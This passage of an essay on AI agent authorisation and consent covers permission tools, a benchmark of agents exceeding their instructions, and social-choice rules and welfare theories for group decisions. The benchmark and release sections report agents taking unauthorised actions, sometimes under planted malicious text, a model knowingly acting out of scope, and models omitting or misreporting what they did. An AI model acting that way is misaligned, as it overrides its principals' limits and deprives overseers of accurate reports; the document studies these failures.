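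ConLeash also addresses one of the earlier worries about consent, because the agent seeking permission does not write the question. The choice of options still matters, since a busy person will probably pick one of those shown.

### What it costs to ask

People stop reading permission requests that come too often, which security researchers call consent fatigue, so an agent that asks before every step is not necessarily the safest. Of the 16 people in Li and colleagues' user study, only three said they normally read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to make the prompts go away. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that human oversight requires the power to intervene and enough understanding of the situation to use it. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them can intervene but lacks that understanding.

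A rough calculation shows how this changes the case for asking. Let p be the chance that a step is outside the scope, L the loss if the agent goes ahead with it, q the chance that the principal reads the question well enough to stop it, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worth it when:

p × q × L > c

If p = 2%, L = 100 and c = 1, the expected gain from asking a principal who always reads carefully is 2, which is more than c, so the agent should ask. If the principal reads carefully only 3 times in 16 (q = 3/16), the expected gain falls to about 0.4, which is less than c. Unnecessary questions also lower q for the questions that matter, which is a reason to save questions for steps where p or L is high.

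Narrower grants are meant to reduce the number of questions without giving the agent blanket permission. In the user study, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the usual prompts, and ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls under permissions they had already given. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. The study was small, though, and Li and colleagues were testing their own program. Participants also chose "Always allow" fairly rarely under the usual prompts, even though they mostly use it to dismiss such prompts, so they may have been more careful in the study than they are at home.

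The calculation also gives no weight to actions outside the agent's scope that cause no loss, because it measures such actions only by the loss that follows.

### A benchmark for authorisation

Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent which of her e-mails she could archive or delete. Along with its suggestions, the agent archives several conversations and deletes a few messages, all of them promotions. Emily has lost nothing important, but she asked for advice and the agent made the decisions for her. The agent would pass most safety tests because they measure harm.

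To measure such cases, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented incidents in which an agent went beyond its instructions. They used language models to help turn these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an "authorization contract" (I, C, O), where I is the instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of specific actions that the instruction does not authorise. An agent commits a violation if it takes any action in O, even if it completes the task and no one is harmed. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the principal's account.

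The test environment doesn't block the actions in O, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions and refuses permission for any action in O, but never volunteers a warning. Every task puts some pressure on the agent. The instruction may be vague, an old instruction may look as if it still applies, or the authorised route may take more steps than a shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text planted by a third party.

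Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it acts. They ran each model in three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. Running each of the 24 configurations once per task produced 6,864 trajectories, or complete records of a run. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the trajectories. A human reviewed 100 of them and agreed with 97 of Claude's verdicts on violations.

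Agents committed violations in 19.2% of trajectories. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents completed 92.2% of tasks. Configurations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within scope.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, though the average hides opposite changes in two of the models:

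| Model | Violations at low effort | Violations at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement and Claude Sonnet 5's deterioration were both statistically significant when results from the three harnesses were pooled, but none of the 12 combinations of model and harness showed a significant change on its own. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will follow its instructions better if it thinks longer.

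Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority, but their data support this only weakly. Across 91 pairs of tasks, agents committed violations in 17.9% of runs when the violation would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer for 87 pairs that differed in the kind of pressure. Ordinary pressures led to violations in 23.5% of runs and planted malicious text in 17.6%, so defending an agent against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

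Agents that consulted the principal before completing the task had a violation rate of 14.0%, against 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't establish that asking prevents violations, since cautious agents may both ask more and violate less. In 214 of the 313 trajectories where the agent committed a violation and asked the principal something, the first question came after the first violation. The simulated principal also reads every message and refuses every unauthorised proposal, unlike real people with consent fatigue.

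Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from incidents in which agents had already exceeded their authority, and added pressure to each. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them is therefore too strong. The benchmark may also miss violations, since it counts only the actions listed in O. Its rates are better suited to comparing agents than to predicting violations in ordinary use. A single run without a violation is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within its authority. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 tasks three times in every configuration, 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs had a violation in at least one of the three runs.

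### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it did so without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence with staying within scope. An agent that learns to overcome obstacles must also learn to recognise which ones are limits set by its principal.

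OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It still has trouble reporting on its own work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) cites OpenAI's safety documentation as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version more often leave out the obstacles they met, and OpenAI is investigating why. These omissions make it harder for a principal to check afterwards whether the agent stayed within scope.

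### Permission checks and trained judgement

A permission check is a constraint that software outside the agent enforces. The alternative is to train the agent to judge for itself what its principal has authorised. Ibrahim and Li favour fixed rules because they do not depend on how a model behaves. A rule produces the same result for the same request, and an auditor can read it later.

A check also works when the agent recognises a limit and ignores it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Teaching an agent to recognise its scope more accurately would not be enough to prevent this.

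Li and colleagues used records of 50 real work sessions to compare ConLeash with the Auto mode of Claude Code, in which a model decides whether an action needs approval. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash flagged the deletion, but Auto mode let it through as an ordinary file operation. Across all the sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings and Auto mode caught six. Li and colleagues used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing, which favours ConLeash. They acknowledge that Auto mode has a different purpose, which is to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

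ConLeash still relies partly on model judgement, because a language model translates each tool call into the four labels before the fixed rules apply, and a wrong label can produce a wrong decision. The rules also cover only what their language can express, so they can fail on instructions that a human assistant would understand. Participants in the user study wrote 48 prohibitions, and three failed because they were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". In another test, the program could not reliably enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because it could not tell an outside address from an internal one.

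The case for trained judgement is that much of an agent's authority is implied. Nobody can list everything that "sort out my travel" permits, and a list short enough to be safe would leave out things Ana plainly wants. If the airline cancels her flight at midnight, a capable agent can infer that she would rather take the morning flight than miss the wedding. It can also recognise when it is unsure and ask her. The benchmark shows that current models do this unreliably. To train them to do it better, developers need examples with agreed answers, but reviewers may not agree on an answer in cases like the performer's show dates.

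Developers can combine fixed checks on actions that are easy to describe and hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and messages to strangers, with trained judgement for everything else. Ana might cap the agent's spending at 400 euros, forbid it to cancel anything, and let it choose the flights. If the only morning flight costs 450 euros, the agent has to wake her up, and if she doesn't answer, she may miss the wedding.

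## The consent of a group

Ana could set limits for her travel agent because the money was hers. The ten residents own their building's budget together, so no resident alone can permit the agent to spend it. If the agent waited until everyone agreed, any one resident could block every plan. So the agent needs a rule for working out, from ten separate reports, what the group permits.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem collective consent. In its model, each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold, and approves the options worth at least that much to them. The residents' threshold is 5. The rule returns the set of options society consents to, which may be all of them, some or none. Somebody chooses among those options in a separate step. In the notation used earlier, the rule supplies F, the set of permitted actions,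 but does not specify the objective J.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority too heavily, or a decisively better option is available. They write a separate rule for each reason and then look for a single rule that accounts for all three.

### Too little support

The simplest rule is an approval threshold. It allows every option that at least a share α of the people approve of, and α can be high or low depending on the stakes. With α at one half, the building's agent may choose any of the three options, since six residents approve of the terrace, nine of the laundry room and ten of the lower charges.

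Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules meet four conditions. Under such a rule, the verdict on an option depends only on what people report about that option, and two options that everybody values equally get the same verdict. It doesn't matter who made which report, and an extra approval never causes an option to fail. These conditions make a threshold easy to defend, but they also prevent it from taking account of how the objectors rank the alternatives. All four residents who disapprove of the terrace rank it last, but the verdict would be the same if they didn't.

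### Moulin's veto

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses an example of 100 people to show that the better choice for a group can depend on what it is deciding. Sixty people rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because most of the public would keep opposing *b*. If they are times for a meeting, *b* is better, since *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are government budgets, choosing *a* would disregard the interests of nearly half the population.

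Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure in 1978 that protects people in the minority. Each voter makes one proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least until one is left. The result can depend on who goes first. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, avoided this by giving the power of veto to groups in proportion to their size. If n people choose among m options, a group of s people can veto

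⌈m × s/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, the forty have a proportional share of 1.2 options, which gives them one veto.

A group blocks an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it and have enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The forty therefore block a. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core, which here contains only b. Moulin proved that the core is never empty. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) note in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* that the core also never contains an option that more than n/m people rank last.

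To block an option, the members of a group must agree on what they prefer to it, which protects compromises. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Moulin's core keeps b. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, consider a stronger version in which people can block an option together even if they prefer different alternatives. The first person then blocks c, the second blocks a, and together they block b, so no option is left.

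For the building, Moulin's rule excludes the terrace, but it also excludes lower charges because the six residents in group A rank them last. That leaves only the laundry room, even though lower charges are the one option all ten residents find acceptable. The rule uses rankings alone, which do not show whether a person's last choice is intolerable or merely the least attractive of several good options.

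### Blocking only what one disapproves of

The disapproval veto core corrects this by letting people block an option only if they disapprove of it. A group S blocks an option c if every member disapproves of c and

share of options that every member prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n

where |S| is the number of people in the group.

The four residents in groups B and C disapprove of the terrace and prefer the other two of the three options to it. They can block it because 2/3 is more than 1 − 4/10. The three residents in group B could not have blocked it alone, because 2/3 is less than 1 − 3/10. The resident in group C also disapproves of the laundry room but prefers only one of the three options to it, and cannot block it because 1/3 is less than 1 − 1/10. The laundry room and lower charges therefore remain.

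A group's veto power is the share of options that it can exclude whatever everyone else reports. Under the disapproval veto core, a group of s people out of n has a veto power of s/n. Three people in ten can exclude the options they like least if these make up less than 30% of the list. In the building, each option is a third of the list, so it takes four residents to exclude one. Moulin showed that no rule can guarantee groups more than s/n without sometimes returning no options.

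The main theorem about this rule concerns any rule that can name the group responsible for each exclusion. It sets four conditions:

- If the people split into two camps with opposite rankings, and one camp disapproves of everything, that camp can block its worst options in proportion to its size.
- Whether a group can block an option depends only on its own members' reports.
- A group keeps its block if a member comes to prefer more options to the one it blocks.
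- A group keeps its block if a member comes to approve more of the other options.

Any rule that meets all four conditions must exclude at least everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. The first condition assumes that minorities should have proportional power, so the result does not prove it. But a designer who accepts proportional power for a completely divided population, along with the other three conditions, must also accept it in less extreme cases.

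Another theorem describes the same rule as a game with budgets, which makes an exclusion easier to explain to the residents. Removing all three options costs 1 in total, or 1/3 each, and each resident can spend almost 1/10. Groups B and C together have almost 4/10, which is enough to remove the terrace. To get something better than the laundry room, the resident in group C would have to remove both the laundry room and the terrace, which costs 2/3, but this resident has less than 1/10.

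This also gives a measure of how safe an option is, which Dong and colleagues define as the number by which everyone's budget could be multiplied before some group could block the option. It is about 6.7 for the laundry room and 0.83 for the terrace. A figure below 1 means that some group can block the option with its ordinary budget.

### Making majority approval count

The disapproval veto core is never empty, so it returns an option even if nobody approves of any. A majority can also fail to block an option if its members disagree about the alternatives. Doubling everybody's budget would solve this problem, since no option could then pass without the approval of at least half the people, but it would also double the power of every small group.

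Dong and colleagues prefer the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the objectors with the people who approve of the option. If a(c) is the number who approve of c, a group S whose members all disapprove of it blocks it when:

|S|/a(c) > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to c

An option that nobody approves of fails automatically. For the terrace, 4/6 is more than 1/3, so groups B and C still block it. For the laundry room, 1/9 is less than 2/3, so it passes. These results are the same as before, but the two rules would give different results if the resident in group C approved of the terrace. The three residents in group B would then fail to block it under the disapproval veto core but would block it under the approval-weighted veto core, because 3/7 is more than 1/3.

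Under this rule, a group of s people in a population of n has veto power s/(n − s), for groups of up to half the population. This is the power the group has in the worst case, when all n − s other people approve of the option it wants to exclude. The ratio is close to s/n for a small group and rises quickly as the group approaches half the population.

| Group's share of the people | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Disapproval veto core with doubled budgets |
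|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Dong and colleagues prove that the approval-weighted core has this veto power and never admits an option that fewer than half the people approve. It always excludes at least as much as the disapproval veto core and never more than the version with doubled budgets. However, it may return nothing, in which case the residents' money stays in the bank. They may object to that outcome too, so it would be sensible to include it as an option from the start, as Mueller did with the status quo.

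The weighted version also handles newcomers better. Suppose two more people move into the building, and both disapprove of the terrace but like the laundry room even less. Under the disapproval veto core, B and C are now 4 of 12, and two thirds is no longer more than 1 − 4/12. The newcomers cannot help the others block the terrace because they do not share their preference for the laundry room. The terrace therefore becomes permissible after two more people object to it. Under the approval-weighted core this can't happen, since new objectors do not change the number who approve.

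### A decisively better option

Membership in either veto core does not depend on whether the group could do better. Dong and colleagues address this with the disapproval Smith set, which is based on comparing options in pairs. A person counts in favour of c over d if they approve of c but not d, or if they disapprove of both and prefer c. A person who approves of both does not count for either. One option is at least as good as another if at least as many people count in its favour. These comparisons can form cycles, so the Smith set contains every option that can reach all the others through a chain of wins or ties.

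Dong and colleagues also prove that if everybody approves of some options, the disapproval Smith set contains exactly those options.Q second theorem shows that using this test on the options that remain after applying the approval-weighted veto core respects all three reasons for withholding consent.

In the building, lower charges are the only option left. They beat the laundry room by one to nil, because the resident in group C approves lower charges but not the laundry room, and the other nine approve both. Yet all nine prefer the laundry room. Letting one person's disapproval outweigh nine people's preferences is a reasonable way to avoid imposing on anyone, but it is an odd meaning for "decisively better". Dong and colleagues suggest an alternative for real elections, based on whether one option is at least as acceptable to everyone as another, but it gives the same result here.

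### Five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One is CoVal, from Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four chatbot responses to prompts that raise questions of values, such as a manager asking how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants could also flag a response as unacceptable. Dong and colleagues used 319 cases in which somebody disapproved of a response, and turned the rankings into utilities with Borda scores, which assign points by rank.

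The political data come from nine surveys of voters. The kidney data are 301 people's views on who should have priority for a transplant, applied to 100 simulated patients. For the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, Dong and colleagues treated 137 countries as voters and invented 100 policies for them to judge. They also generated 600 elections, each with 50 voters and five candidates.

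The table counts the cases where a rule allowed at least one option that violates a principle the rule was not built to protect.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold admits an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core admits an option that fewer than half approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
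| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto core did neither in any case, as the theorems guarantee. The disapproval veto core could fail badly. In the median political case, only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option it admitted. In seven CoVal cases and 106 synthetic ones, the disapproval Smith set on its own also admitted options that fewer than half the people approved of.

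In 175 of the CoVal cases, there was at least one response that everybody accepted. In 132 of these, the approval-weighted core also admitted responses that some people didn't accept. Combining the core with the Smith set removed all of those responses, but in some datasets it left very few options. On the kidney data, the combined rule usually left about one patient out of 100, so it made most of a choice that it was only meant to limit.

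"Could block" in the table means that a group could block the option under the disapproval veto core. Someone who thinks a majority should normally prevail would not call those 50 CoVal cases failures. The cases show that the two standards often give different results in practice, but not which standard is right.

The data also measure consent only indirectly. In the kidney and Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues inferred approvals from fitted or reported weights, so nobody said which patients or policies they could accept. In CoVal, an annotator who flagged nothing counts as approving every response, but flags were optional, so not flagging a response is weak evidence of approving it. Hitzig and colleagues themselves caution that a sample of about 1,000 people who chose to take part cannot support strong claims about people in general.

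### When people misreport

Dong and colleagues assume that people report truthfully, but residents who know the rule have a reason to misreport. Under the combined rule, lower charges win, although everyone in group A would prefer the laundry room. Suppose two members of group A report a threshold of 6 instead of 5, so that lower charges count as unacceptable to them. The laundry room then beats lower charges by two to one and is the only option left. The two residents each gain 2 units of utility.

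They can report their order of preference truthfully and need only be a little more demanding about what counts as acceptable, which nobody can check. The resident in group C, who really finds the laundry room unacceptable, has no further objection to make.

Voters can misreport rankings too. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who judges a set of options by its worst member can quickly calculate how to misreport under Moulin's original rule. Given general theorems on strategic voting, there is little hope of removing such incentives altogether. An agent could at least ask residents for their thresholds before telling them the options, though it is hard to say what is acceptable in the abstract.

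### Who writes the list

The rules also take the list of options as given, so whoever writes the list can change the result without changing anyone's report. If the agent lists a wooden terrace and a stone one as separate options, and groups B and C dislike them equally, those residents prefer only two of the four options to either terrace. That is half the options, which is less than 1 − 4/10, so both terraces are in the disapproval veto core. With four versions, the terrace would also be in the approval-weighted core. The Smith set would still exclude every version, but only because everyone approves of lower charges.

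Adding an option that nobody wants can have the same effect. If the agent adds a gold statue that every resident ranks last, groups B and C again prefer only two of four options to the terrace and can't block it. Researchers have looked for veto rules without this weakness. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) notes that Kondratev and Ianovski studied such rules in 2024 and included independence from unanimous losers among the properties they examined.

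The problem is worse for an agent that generates its own options, since a language model can write endless versions of a proposal. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights options by how often a chosen source produces them. In the paper's example, a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A small minority can block the insults because the insults make up so little of the model's output.

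The agent can apply this version without seeing every possible option. Chooi and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε, so a group of 30% can block an option only if it prefers more than 70% plus ε of the source's output to that option. They prove that, by sampling roughly 1/ε² options and asking people a similar number of questions, an algorithm can with high probability find an option that no such group can block. But the choice of source affects which options each group can block. For example, terraces would be harder to block if the source were a model that mostly proposes terraces. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source must be broadly acceptable to the people it affects, so the group has to agree on the source as well.

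### Permission or acceptability

Even with honest reports and a fair list, the laundry room passes both veto cores although the resident in group C objects. On the account of consent given earlier, that resident has not permitted anything. Dong and colleagues say that readers may replace "consent" with "approval" without misunderstanding their work. Their rules identify what a group can reasonably accept, but binding a person who disagrees to the result requires a further reason.

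The agent plausibly does not need each resident's consent to spend the shared budget, because no resident has a personal right to decide how the money is spent. The photograph from the party is different because Ben has a claim of his own. Suppose ten people appear in it and all but Ben approve of posting it. To block the post, Ben would need to prefer more than 9/10 of the options to posting, but with only two options, he prefers just half. Both veto cores therefore allow the post. The Smith set would protect him if everyone could accept leaving the picture out, but if Ana reports that this is unacceptable to her, the two options tie and the post is allowed.

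An agent should therefore check individual claims first and apply a group rule only to the options that remain. *Individual Powers and Social Consent* (Ju, 2005) offers a way to combine individual claims with group consent. Its model gives particular people powers over particular issues, and those powers may depend on the consent of others. A right to decide something entirely for oneself is a special case. In the building, a resident could have such a right over their own image but need enough neighbours to agree before installing a noisy appliance.

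The model counts only the people whom the designer has listed as voters. If the list contains only residents, a terrace can pass as something society consents to without a report from the family next door, who would hear it. Dong and colleagues assume that the legitimacy of a result depends on how well it respects the input of those it affects, but an agent cannot use their rules to identify whose input is missing.

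The residents might also have consented to the rule itself, for instance by signing an agreement when they moved in. That would be a real act of permission, and it could bind the resident in group C to decisions they dislike. The consent would still have to be valid, which is doubtful for someone who had nowhere else to live.

People can sometimes resolve a disagreement by talking, before a rule is needed to settle it. Dong and colleagues regard their work as complementary to the consent assemblies proposed by Kyi and others, in which facilitators encourage people to negotiate over how organisations use data. If the resident in group C objects to the laundry room because the machines would run at night, the others could agree to switch them off at ten, and the agent could ask everyone again. If the objection remains, the agent should record that nine residents approved and one did not, and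 should not tell the tenth that they agreed.

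## Fairness as a function of people's welfare

The rules for group consent can leave the building's agent with several permitted options, so it still needs an objective J to choose among them. One way to include fairness in J is to use a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into a single score for each option. The agent can then pick the option with the highest score. Fairness in this sense concerns who ends up with what. Fairness can also mean equal error rates across groups, or giving each group influence in proportion to its size, and those need different formulas.

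### One formula and three choices

Economists often use a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, ρ (rho), which Anthony Atkinson applied to the measurement of inequality in 1970:

W(a) = Σ uᵢ(a)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ can be zero or any positive number, and when ρ is 1 the formula is replaced by Σ ln uᵢ(a), the sum of the natural logarithms of the utilities. Utilities must be above zero. A larger ρ penalises inequality more, because a small gain to someone whose utility is u counts in proportion to u^(−ρ). If ρ is 0, a gain counts the same whoever receives it. A gain to a resident whose utility is 2 counts five times as much as the same gain to a resident whose utility is 10 if ρ is 1, and 25 times as much if ρ is 2.

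When ρ is 0, the score is the sum of utilities, which utilitarians want to maximise. When ρ is 1, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. This ranks the options in the same order as the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. As ρ grows without limit, only the worst-off person's utility matters, and making that utility as large as possible is called maximin.

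If all three of the building's options are permitted, each function picks a different one:

| Welfare function | Roof terrace | Laundry room | Lower charges | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 0) | 73 | 66 | 50 | Terrace |
| Product, as a sum of logarithms (ρ = 1) | 17.97 | 18.61 | 16.09 | Laundry room |
| Minimum (ρ → ∞) | 1 | 3 | 5 | Lower charges |

The terrace has the highest sum because six residents like it so much. The resident in group C gets only 1 unit from it, which lowers the product and is the only value that counts towards the minimum. The laundry room ranks first for every ρ between about 0.7 and 5, so residents who disagree about the exact value of ρ may still agree on the choice.

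### Comparing one resident with another

Halving every utility in group A gives each resident there 5 from the terrace, 3.5 from the laundry room and 2.5 from lower charges. These residents still rank the options in the same order and would accept the same gambles among them. The agent therefore can't tell from their behaviour which set of numbers is right, just as you can't tell from looking at a road whether to measure it in miles or kilometres.

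The utilities now sum to 43 for the terrace, 45 for the laundry room and 35 for lower charges, so the option with the highest sum changes to the laundry room. The option with the highest minimum also changes to the laundry room, because lower charges leave group A with 2.5, less than the 3 that the resident in group C gets from the laundry room. The option with the highest product stays the same, because halving six people's utilities divides every option's product by 64, which doesn't change their order.

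The sum and the minimum both require comparing welfare between people, which can't be done from their preferences alone. The agent has to know whether a unit of welfare for one resident is worth as much as a unit for another to use the sum, and who is worst off to use the minimum. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such comparisons.

The product avoids the problem of units but needs a zero point for each person. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) multiplies people's gains over a baseline without cooperation. Suppose that leaving the money in the bank is already worth 2 to each resident in group A and nothing to anyone else. Group A's gains are then 8, 5 and 3, and the terrace beats the laundry room by 16.64 to 16.59. Group A gets its way because it has less to lose if the deal fails. This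 is a reasonable description of how self-interested people bargain, but it is doubtful as an account of fairness. John Rawls denied that sharing by bargaining strength was a conception of justice at all.

A designer could rescale every resident's scores so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The sum then favours the terrace by 6.0 to 5.9. But this treats a resident who hardly cares as having as much at stake as everyone else. Measuring gains by what people would pay gives rich residents too much weight, since 50 euros means less to them than to poor residents. Each method involves a judgement about how much each resident's gains matter, and the designer should at least check whether a different method would change the choice.

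Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to the formula's inputs because a utility records what someone prefers but not why. A person who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The resident in group C may want lower charges because she can't pay her heating bill or because she dislikes seeing her neighbours enjoy themselves, and either reason could produce a utility of 5. They want models that include reasons, though they describe such models as still mostly theoretical.

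### Harsanyi and Rawls

Whoever sets ρ decides how much the worst-off resident counts, and the residents may ask why they should accept that person's choice. The contractualist answer is that a principle is justified if the people it governs would agree to it under fair conditions.

Real negotiations are rarely fair, since the parties know their own advantages and use them. Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, where they can't favour themselves because they don't know which member of society they will be. This was also one of Gabriel's suggestions for AI. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, the veil hides social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions.

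The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s to argue for average utility. His argument has three premises:

- The chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the n people.
- She will have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
- She is rational, in the sense that she maximises expected utility, which means each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and added up.

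She therefore values an option at its average welfare, Σ (1/n) uᵢ(a). In the building, the average is 7.3 for the terrace, 6.6 for the laundry room and 5 for lower charges. When the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so choosing them still requires comparing different people's welfare.

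Rawls disagreed with Harsanyi's first premise. He held that people behind the veil have no grounds for assigning probabilities, equal or otherwise, to their place in society. They are also choosing once, for their whole lives, and might end up in a position they could not bear. So they should choose the principle under which the worst position is best. In the building, that means protecting themselves against being the resident in group C.

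In 1975 Harsanyi replied that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street, because the worst outcome is being run over. He thought equal probabilities were the natural way to express impartiality. Rawls answered that he meant maximin only for an unusual choice, in which people know very little, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face alternatives that could be disastrous, and not for ordinary choices under risk.

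The building's agent does not face that kind of choice, because the residents know that six of them are in group A, three in B and one in C, and the worst outcome is an unwanted terrace. Rawls's own conditions therefore give little reason to use maximin here. Harsanyi's argument fits better, but only for someone who accepts that the utilities are comparable and that gains to others can make up for one person's loss.

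### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected that last idea. On his account, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People know who they are when they object, and each objects only on their own behalf. In his best-known example, a man called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

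A crude measure of a resident's complaint against an option is how much they lose compared with their favourite. The largest complaint against the terrace is 4, from the resident in group C. The largest against the laundry room is 3, and the largest against lower charges is 5, both from each resident in group A. The laundry room therefore has the smallest maximum complaint. Maximin favoured lower charges because it depends only on how badly off people end up, not on what they give up.

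Scanlon would not accept this arithmetic as it stands, because he thinks the strength of an objection also depends on how badly off the person already is, whether they are being treated unfairly, and other reasons that are not part of a utility. The word "reasonably" in his test is hard to formalise, and a formula can only replace it with somebody's measure of how strong a complaint is. The measure used here also compares losses between people, so it has the same problem of units.

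### Rawls's principle and one agent's choices

Rawls's theory differs in three ways from rules that maximise the minimum utility, which programmers often call Rawlsian. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out his two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Liberties come first, so they are constraints in the terms used earlier, and maximin applies to what remains.

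Rawls also measured advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims. This avoids comparing utilities. The resident in group C might be the richest person in the building and simply hard to please. Under the formula, the decision would still go her way, although Rawls would not count her among the least advantaged.

Finally, his principles govern the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions taken together. He wrote in 1974 that he intended maximin as a large-scale principle, not for small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat patients. Choosing between a terrace and a laundry room is surely a small-scale case too.

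The case for applying Rawls's principle to AI is stronger when one system makes decisions for millions of people. Scholars disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure, according to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. Some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, which leaves out private companies. Others include any institution whose effects are profound enough, which might cover a system that allocates housing or credit across a country. Even then, the principle would apply to the system's overall effect on people's prospects rather than to each decision. An agent that maximised the minimum in each decision could favour different people from one decision to the next, or favour someone who is badly placed in one decision but well placed in every other.

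### Choosing an assistant's principle behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what people would actually choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, put a version of that question to 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had more trees than others. The participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow, either helping the most disadvantaged players or collecting as many trees as possible by helping players in the richer fields. Only half the participants knew which field was theirs when they chose. Participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest.

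The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in the two conditions. A ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Played as a real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
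| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 235 | No significant effect |

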